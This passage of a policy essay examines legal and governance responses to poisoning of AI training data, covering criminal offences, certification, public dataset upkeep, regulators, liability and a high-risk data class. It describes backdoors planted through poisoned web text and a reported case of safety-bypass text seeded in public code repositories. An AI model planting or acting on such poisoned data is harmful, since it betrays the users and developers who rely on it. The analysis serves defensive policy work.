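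The delay between poisoning and discovery makes this worse. If someone plants text in June 2026, a developer trains on it in 2027 and a customer discovers the backdoor in 2029, many hosts will already have deleted the logs that could identify the writer. US prosecutors generally have five years to bring CFAA charges. A victim can sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage, so a late discovery need not end a civil claim. Prosecutions under Section 3 have no time limit, but that helps little without evidence. By contrast, maintenance staff noticed the deletion of the 89 terabytes within a day, and the company went to the police seven weeks later.

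Many of the most capable attackers are beyond the reach of the courts. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* lists the Pravda network as a threat to defence AI, and Russia won't hand over its operators. Governments can still seize attackers' infrastructure. In 2024 the US Department of Justice seized 32 domains that a different Russian influence campaign had used. Seizing a domain stops later crawls from collecting its pages, but copies already in datasets remain.

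Nobody appears to have been convicted of poisoning a training dataset. In January 2026 the US Department of Justice won a conviction against the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, but for stealing AI secrets. The Beijing engineer deleted data and Tian altered code. The judgment against Tian did not end his career. UDN reports that investors have put $30 million into his new AI company at a valuation of $200 million.

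Legal action is therefore most likely to deter employees, contractors and activists who use their own names, because they have jobs or assets to lose and a court can find them. Filtering and controls on sources protect a developer from anonymous commenters and foreign states better than legal action does.

### Would a specific offence help?

Some lawyers think the existing offences don't fully cover data poisoning. The Ukrainian commentator Oleksii Kostenko points out that an attacker no longer has to break into a server or change code, so poisoning doesn't always fit traditional crimes. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), researchers at Beijing's police force, call for additions to Chinese law on AI crime more generally.

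*大模型刑事风险的数据犯罪规制模式*, a Chinese law article, argues for interpreting existing data crimes to cover the input, computation and output stages of a large model. It also proposes a new offence of illegally processing data, with graduated penalties. Prosecutors would have to prove a harmful result. This would protect harmless experiments, but prosecutors would still have the problem of tracing damage to one person's data. China published a draft Cybercrime Prevention Law for comment in January 2026, according to the law firm Merits & Tree.

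In the United States, the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a bill from Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis, named data poisoning as one of four techniques for attacking AI. It would have set up a centre at the National Security Agency to study these techniques, according to The Verge Today, and a database of AI security incidents, including near misses, according to Dataconomy (2024). The bill, which lapsed, provided for research and reporting on poisoning but created no offence that artists or researchers could be charged with.

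*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* examined ten state bills on the most powerful models. The bills regulate developers and don't target researchers, but none protects security research done with the help of an AI model. In Britain, Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, answered a parliamentary question about AI and cybercrime in June 2026 by pointing to the AI Security Institute's research, including its study of poisoning.

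Researchers already face some legal risk. Carlini's and Graf's teams both avoided putting poisoned data on live sites. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but this doesn't stop a company from suing. Britain plans to reform its Computer Misuse Act. The Record reports that the proposed protection for researchers is limited, and that sources believe the government designed the changes mainly to reduce its own legal exposure.

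A badly drafted offence could also criminalise the use of tools that governments support. The Australian Federal Police helped Monash University create Silverer, which lets people alter their own photographs so that others can't use them in deepfakes. A law against any deliberate change to data that might reach an AI model would cover people who use Silverer, as well as artists who use Glaze.

A narrower offence could require intent to seriously harm people who use the model, or to make it obey hidden commands. It could exempt changes to one's own pictures, and researchers' tests on their own copies or with the site owner's permission. Permission would then matter much less under the law. The offence could cover someone who published backdoor text on their own site, but not an editor who made an honest mistake on Wikipedia. Prosecutors would still have to find the person and prove what they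 intended.

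## Choosing who should oversee training data: the governance models proposed

Criminal law can punish some poisoners afterwards, but it gives dataset publishers and AI developers little reason to secure their data. Suppose the five developers who trained on the same poisoned dataset would each save $200,000 in repairs if it were thoroughly cleaned, at a cost of $500,000. Together they would save $1 million, but none of them would pay for the clean-up alone. Three could split the bill and still gain, though each would rather be one of the two that pay nothing.

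Training data has problems of both externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on outsiders, and information asymmetry, in which one side of a deal knows more than the other. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) include both in the economic case for governing data.

### Why nobody pays for clean shared data

The people best placed to secure public data earn little from doing so. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) points out that organisations such as the Wikimedia Foundation bear the growing cost of serving AI crawlers and moderating content, and asks whether AI developers owe them support. Delaying each Wikipedia snapshot by a day would add to Wikimedia's work, and much of the benefit would go to AI companies.

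Small publishers have even less to spend. According to *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026), only the creators of a public dataset maintain it. Students graduate, grants end, download links break, and no institution takes over the work. If the domain behind a broken link expires, an attacker can buy it.

*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open language-model projects, also found that data curation gets much less attention and money than model training. An interviewee from BAAI, a Chinese research institute, said Common Crawl needed extra processing but the Pile, a public text collection, came already cleaned. Developers who treat a dataset as already clean depend on someone else's cleaning, which was probably done to improve quality, not to find poison.

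Buyers can't correct this because ordinary tests don't reliably reveal poisoning. In several of the experiments described earlier, poisoned models scored as well as clean ones, and sometimes better. A supplier that spends $50,000 checking a dataset therefore has trouble charging more for it, and a rival that skips the checks can undercut its price.

Developers have some incentive to act on their own, since a backdoor in a product would damage the company's reputation. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, accept this but conclude that market incentives alone are unlikely to lead companies to fund the research and engineering required. They cite the case of a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who reportedly used text in public code repositories to plant a way around the safety rules of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. Their source is an account the researcher co-wrote,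 so the case needs independent confirmation.

A governance model therefore has to change what people outside the largest AI companies do. It should reach data hosts, small developers, foreign suppliers and the makers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders should be able to measure compliance. Cost also matters, as do the risks that officials will use the rules for censorship or that the rules will shut out small firms.

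### Leaving it to company policies

Companies can already govern their own data. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes that a company keep an "AI bill of materials" for every model it uses, listing the training data sources, later fine-tuning and any modifications. *CORTEX* (2025), a method for scoring AI risks, recommends automatic data checks, supplier audits and red-teaming, in which a friendly team tries to poison the dataset.

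CORTEX gives training data poisoning an average risk score of 0.756, in its "High" tier, and most of its simulations fell between 0.74 and 0.77. That narrow range reflects the simulation's assumptions and doesn't measure how often companies suffer poisoning. A company could lower its score by entering more optimistic assumptions about its own controls.

Self-governance is quick and fairly cheap, and the company's own staff know the data best. A company can also use its contracts to impose conditions on foreign suppliers. Self-governance carries little risk of censorship beyond the company's own choices, and small firms can adopt as much of a policy as they can afford.

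The policy's main weakness is that it covers only parties bound by the contracts. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites Cobbe and colleagues' term "accountability horizon" for companies' limited view of the supply chain beyond their direct contract partners. A chatbot's developer may know which firm sold it a dataset, but not whom that firm hired to write the examples. The owner of the bicycle repair site has no contract with anyone in the chain.

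The people in charge can also ignore a company's rules. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior leaders can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. An outsider who sees only the published policy can't tell whether anyone follows it.

### An industry standard with independent certification

Under certification, an outside auditor, rather than the company itself, would vouch for the company's data. Comiter (2019), in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, proposed "AI Security Compliance" programmes modelled on the security rules for payment cards. Before building a system, an organisation would weigh the system's value, how easily someone could attack it, the damage an attack could do, what would be lost by not using AI and the available alternatives. For each dataset, it would ask how an adversary could have manipulated the data and whether the adversary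 knew the data was being collected.

Organisations would also keep a map of which systems share which datasets, so that if a dataset was compromised, they would know at once which systems to repair. Comiter wanted the programme to be compulsory for government systems, companies selling AI to the government and high-risk private uses, and optional for everyone else. Regulators could treat a company more leniently after an attack if it had made a good-faith effort to comply.

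Nobody appears to have built the programme as Comiter described it. The EU AI Act also puts its heaviest duties on high-risk uses, but that isn't evidence that his paper influenced it. The Pentagon's planned security framework for the AI it buys comes closer to his condition on government sales. Comiter wanted the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to run the military programme, but it became part of a larger Pentagon office in 2022. Banerjee and Aarne wrote in June 2026 that nobody had yet defined security levels for AI integrity, although a framework from the think tank RAND addresses the theft of model weights.

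Comiter advised operators of critical systems not to share their data by default, because an attacker who knows the dataset can plan a better attack. Graf and colleagues agree that openly documented datasets may be easier to target, as may models for languages with little text online. But this advice suits shared training data poorly, because secrecy would also stop outsiders from finding poison in a public dataset and warning its other users. Comiter acknowledged that his rules conflicted with openness and suggested audits by a trusted third party.

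His model, the payment-card standard, dates from 2004. Shops accept it through their contracts with banks, so the card companies didn't need a new law. The largest shops undergo an outside assessment, while most small ones fill in a questionnaire, which keeps their costs down.

The evidence that the payment card security standard reduced harm is mixed. The US retailer Target was certified in September 2013, and within weeks intruders began stealing details of about 40 million cards. Verizon, which investigates such thefts, reported in 2015 that none of the breached companies it had examined over ten years was fully compliant at the time of the breach. This suggests that the rules help companies that follow them, but investigators who arrive after a breach can usually find a broken rule. A fair test would compare similar companies with and without certificates, which is hard to do because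 nearly every shop that takes cards has to follow the same standard.

An AI company that hired its own data auditor would create a conflict of interest that already exists in food safety. Growers commonly choose and pay for their own audits, so an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to score them generously. In July 2011 an auditor gave Jensen Farms, a Colorado melon grower, 96 points out of 100, and Listeria on its melons then killed 33 people.

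A data certificate could at least report a specific measurement. If an auditor runs the planted-poison test described earlier with 300 new documents and the developer's filters catch all of them, the auditor can be 95% confident that the filters would catch at least 99% of similar documents, because a filter that caught exactly 99% would have only a 5% chance of catching all 300. The result doesn't show how well the filters catch other kinds of poison, so the certificate should state which kinds the auditor planted and expire after about a year.

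An audit costing $100,000 would add 0.1% to a $100 million training budget but 20% to a university project's $500,000 budget. Like the payment-card standard, a data standard could let small developers complete a questionnaire instead of a full audit, though a questionnaire would not measure what share of poisoned data a filter catches. Open-weight developers and foreign suppliers could apply for the certificate if their customers wanted it. Free data hosts have no paying customers to ask for one, so certification alone would not improve oversight of the main source of pretraining data.

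### Public money for shared datasets

Lohn (2021) started from those shared sources in *Poison in the Well*, a CSET policy brief. He compared machine learning with OpenSSL, a free encryption program that a handful of volunteers maintained. In 2014, an OpenSSL flaw called Heartbleed left at least 44 of the 100 most popular websites open to data theft.

Lohn wanted the US defence and intelligence agencies to list the datasets, models and code libraries that critical systems use most. The government would then keep a repository of known-good versions, with scores for how confident researchers were in each one. Even a list of hashes would let developers check what they had downloaded. He also called for grants to clean up shared resources and for more competitions in detecting attacks.

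Only parts of this have happened:

- The competitions grew. In 2021 the government's TrojAI programme tested only simple image models, and Lohn asked other agencies to copy and expand it. Later rounds included language models. Even so, the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* warns that organisations must accept that any large dataset may contain adversarial content.
- The software inventories he wanted can now list datasets, but no law requires most AI developers to produce one.
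- No public repository of approved training datasets has appeared.
- Lohn's complaint that machine-learning libraries rarely checked hashes still partly holds, as img2dataset's default setting shows.

Public funding for open datasets has gained support. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) argues that free datasets can't rely on ordinary business models and that governments should pay at least part of the cost. It also notes that earlier versions of a dataset often stay online after the publisher has removed harmful content. A funded maintainer could keep a list of withdrawn versions and contact the sites that still host them.

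Funding would need to come with rules about who may change the data. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes a governed commons from data that is merely open to everyone. It gives Common Voice, whose volunteers record speech and dedicate it to the public domain, as one of the clearest examples of a governed commons, and uses the disputes over large scraped collections such as LAION-5B to illustrate data that is merely open. It also cites proposals from the GovLab and the Open Future Foundation for building governed data commons.

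Reviewing small datasets would be affordable. If reading 10,000 short examples takes 170 hours, reading 100 fine-tuning datasets of that size would take 17,000 hours, or about $510,000 at $30 an hour. Nobody could read a web crawl of billions of pages, so public staff could not justify labeling one "known-good." They could instead publish hashes of the crawl, keep older copies for comparison and respond to reports of poisoned pages.

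Two attacks on software libraries show when signing would help. In 2018, according to Lohn, an attacker stole the password of the developer of SSH Decorator, a Python library, and changed the code to send out users' secret keys. A signature made with a separate key could have exposed the change if users had checked it. In the other case, a tired volunteer handed over Event-Stream, a library with two million downloads a week, and the new maintainer added code to steal Bitcoin. A signature wouldn't have helped because the new maintainer had the right to publish.

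Russian hackers entered American companies and government agencies through a malicious SolarWinds update that carried the company's own valid signature. Signing also does little if people ignore it. PyPI, the main download site for Python code, dropped an older signing system in 2023 after finding that many of the keys were missing or unusable. These cases show which attacks signing can stop, but not how much total harm it has prevented.

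Public upkeep reaches data hosts directly, and small developers, open-weight projects and foreign users would benefit for free. Progress is fairly easy to measure through published hashes and how long it takes to remove a reported page. However, a single trusted repository would attract attackers, and a government that funds the approved copies could favour the sources it likes. Other countries might also distrust an American list.

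Lohn wanted the United States to keep its lead in hosting shared resources, and warned that cutting rivals off could lead them to build their own platforms. He also suggested international talks on declaring some resources, such as self-driving datasets, off-limits to attack. Unlike most of these governance models, such an agreement would target governments that poison data, though it would be hard to prove that a government had broken it.

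### A regulator with the power to inspect

A regulator could require access to records that companies prefer to keep secret. *Smart Data Portfolios* (Yalta and Yalta, 2026) borrows its design from financial supervision, in which a regulator limits a bank's risk but lets the bank choose its investments.

A company would divide its data into categories, such as billing records or web text, and record the share of training that each one receives. The regulator could ban a category or set a minimum and maximum share for it. It would also cap a risk score, σ:

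σ = αF + βP + γR

F measures how unevenly the model performs across groups of people. P measures defects in the data's quality and provenance records. R measures how much performance changes under ordinary shifts, such as newer data. All three run from 0 to 1, and the regulator chooses the weights α, β and γ. The company picks the mix that gives the best performance within the cap.

Suppose the weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 and the cap is 0.3. A mix made mostly of web text might have F = 0.2, P = 0.6 and R = 0.1. Its score would be 0.06 + 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.38, which is above the cap. If the company reduced P to 0.35 by replacing part of the web text with better-documented sources, the score would fall to 0.255 and the mix would pass.

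If an attacker added 250 poisoned documents to one of the well-documented sources, none of the three measures would need to change, so the score would stay at 0.255. Yalta and Yalta designed R to test harmless shifts and didn't include attacks. If the poison also improved ordinary test scores, as it did in some experiments, the method could favour the poisoned mix.

A regulator could fix this by adding a term for the share of planted poison that gets past the company's filters. With a weight of 0.4, a filter that missed 10% of the poison would raise the score to 0.295, which still passes, and one that missed 60% would raise it to 0.495. The existing limits on each category could also help against attacks like Phantom Transfer by capping the text from any one supplier or model.

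Yalta and Yalta illustrate the method with a telephone company and leave detailed empirical testing to future work. Finding the best mix of data requires training and testing a model on many candidate mixes, though a company can save computing by building on the results for similar ones. Large developers already do something like this, but a small developer might pay more to justify its data than to train on it.

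Sackley, writing for the University of Southampton, asks which regulator would oversee training data. In Britain the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology leads on AI safety, the National Cyber Security Centre covers cybersecurity and the research funder UKRI pays for data infrastructure. None of them is responsible for the integrity of training data. Sackley calls for Britain to treat provenance as national infrastructure and proposes that a Southampton research group help build the framework, so he isn't a neutral judge of who should build it. The National Cyber Security Centre has the most relevant expertise, but it gives advice and cannot fine companies.

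Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise exercises in which intelligence staff test AI companies' computer security and private security firms try to poison the most advanced models. A planned attack would test a company's defences much better than reviewing its documents would. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend voluntary security frameworks from NIST and new government research programmes. They limit their proposals to the most advanced systems to spare smaller developers the cost, but this also leaves out most publishers of the data those systems use.

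A regulator can enforce rules on a foreign company that sells in its market, but it can't easily inspect a foreign website or recall open weights that people have already downloaded. Wide powers over training data also carry the greatest risk of censorship, because an official who can order the removal of backdoors could also have a newspaper's articles removed.

### Liability for developers and suppliers

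Under a liability rule, people harmed by a poisoned model could sue, and the risk of paying damages would encourage companies to take care without officials having to inspect anything in advance. But if poisoned data caused $10 million of harm and victims could prove where the fault came from only 5% of the time, the developer would expect to pay $500,000. If it considered only the money, it would spend no more than that on preventing the harm.

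The main weakness of relying on liability is that fault is hard to prove. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* cites legal research showing that training data, model development and later uses create long chains of possible liability. A hospital might sue the company that sold its system, but that company would blame the model's maker, who would blame a public dataset with no owner worth suing.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to address this. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. A separate directive on defective products, which covers software and AI placed on the market after 9 December 2026, exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business.

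That exemption protects volunteers, and a rule on training data would need a similar one. If the publisher of a free dataset could owe millions for a page that a stranger had poisoned, the sensible choice would be to withdraw the dataset. Small companies might not be able to buy the insurance that large ones could. Foreign suppliers with no local assets could ignore a judgment.

Liability can work under the right conditions, as it did with payment cards. In October 2015, American card companies began charging the cost of counterfeit fraud to whichever side, the bank or the shop, hadn't adopted chip cards. Visa later reported that this fraud had fallen by more than 80% at shops that had switched, though criminals turned to online purchases. The rule worked partly because everyone could see whether a shop had a chip terminal.

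Nobody can see whether a dataset is clean, so a comparable rule would have to be based on a precaution that people can see. For example, a supplier that couldn't produce page addresses, collection times and hashes could have to pay for tracing the poison. A supplier with complete records would owe less, much as Comiter proposed leniency for companies that had made an honest effort. This would reward suppliers for keeping the records that investigators need, without asking them to guarantee clean data.

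### A legal class for high-risk data

Oleksii Kostenko, writing on the Ukrainian site izvestia.kiev.ua, proposes regulating the data itself through a legal class of high-risk data, analogous to high-risk AI systems. He argues that regulators concentrate on what AI systems produce when they should trace what goes into them. Owners would have to certify and audit high-risk data, follow storage rules, document every change and submit to independent review. Hashes and provenance registers would provide the evidence for assigning legal responsibility.

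Kostenko is particularly concerned about public datasets used in courts, medicine, defence and government, because responsibility for them is spread among many people. He recognises a conflict between open science and the care these institutions owe the public. His article doesn't give costs or explain how officials would enforce the rules.

It is difficult to decide which data should be classed as high-risk. A page on brake pads seems harmless, but a general-purpose model trained on it may also advise a hospital. Classifying data by how people use the model would make nearly all pretraining data high-risk, while classifying it by subject would let an attacker put a backdoor in a low-risk page, such as one about gardening. The high-risk class makes most sense for fine-tuning data in specialised fields, such as medical records, where the purpose is clear and the owner is known.

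Food traceability is a close comparison for tracking training data. A 2022 US rule requires companies that handle certain foods, including leafy greens, soft cheeses and shell eggs, to keep extra records and be able to give them to officials within 24 hours. The government won't enforce the rule before July 2028, so it's too early to know whether it reduces illness. In an earlier trial, Walmart cut the time needed to trace a package of mangoes from seven days to 2.2 seconds. That would help the company withdraw bad fruit sooner, but the trial didn't measure whether fewer people became ill.

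Officials could choose the listed foods partly by studying past outbreaks. Nobody has a comparable record of data-poisoning incidents, so the first list of high-risk data would depend on judgment. A company that wanted to keep out competitors could lobby for a list that only large firms could afford to comply with.

### The models compared

| Model | Whom it reaches best | Whom it mostly misses | What an outsider can measure | Main cost | Risk of censorship or exclusion |
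| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company policies | The company and its contractors, including foreign ones | Free data hosts | Very little without access | Staff time | Low |
| Independent certification | Firms whose customers ask for it, including open-weight developers | Free data hosts | Catch rate on planted poison | Audit fees | Small firms priced out |
| Public upkeep | Data hosts and everyone who uses their data | Private datasets | Hashes and speed of repairs | Public money | Officials may favour approved sources |
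| Inspecting regulator | Companies that sell in its market | Foreign hosts; weights already downloaded | Records and catch rate | Inspectors and paperwork | High for both |
| Liability | Companies with assets | Anonymous publishers; distant suppliers | Whether records exist | Insurance and lawsuits | Free datasets may disappear |
| High-risk data class | Owners of specialised data | Ordinary web pages | Certificates and change histories | Audits and storage | Depends on who writes the list |

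Of these models, only public upkeep gives hosts of free data the means to do more. Certification and inspection are better at revealing whether a developer's own filters work. There is good reason to give the two tasks to different organisations, because a body that both funds the approved datasets and tests developers' filters would have an interest in finding its own data clean.

The danger of censorship depends largely on what the overseer is allowed to judge. An inspector can check whether someone changed a page after a developer approved it, or whether a filter catches planted triggers, without deciding which political opinions are acceptable. China's standards combine such checks with judgments about political content. Shared blocklists of propaganda sites also come closer to political judgment, because the Pravda network's articles are openly political and nobody has to tamper with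 them. If a public body keeps such a list, it should publish the reason for each entry and let site owners appeal to someone outside that body. A developer could then use the list without accepting every entry.
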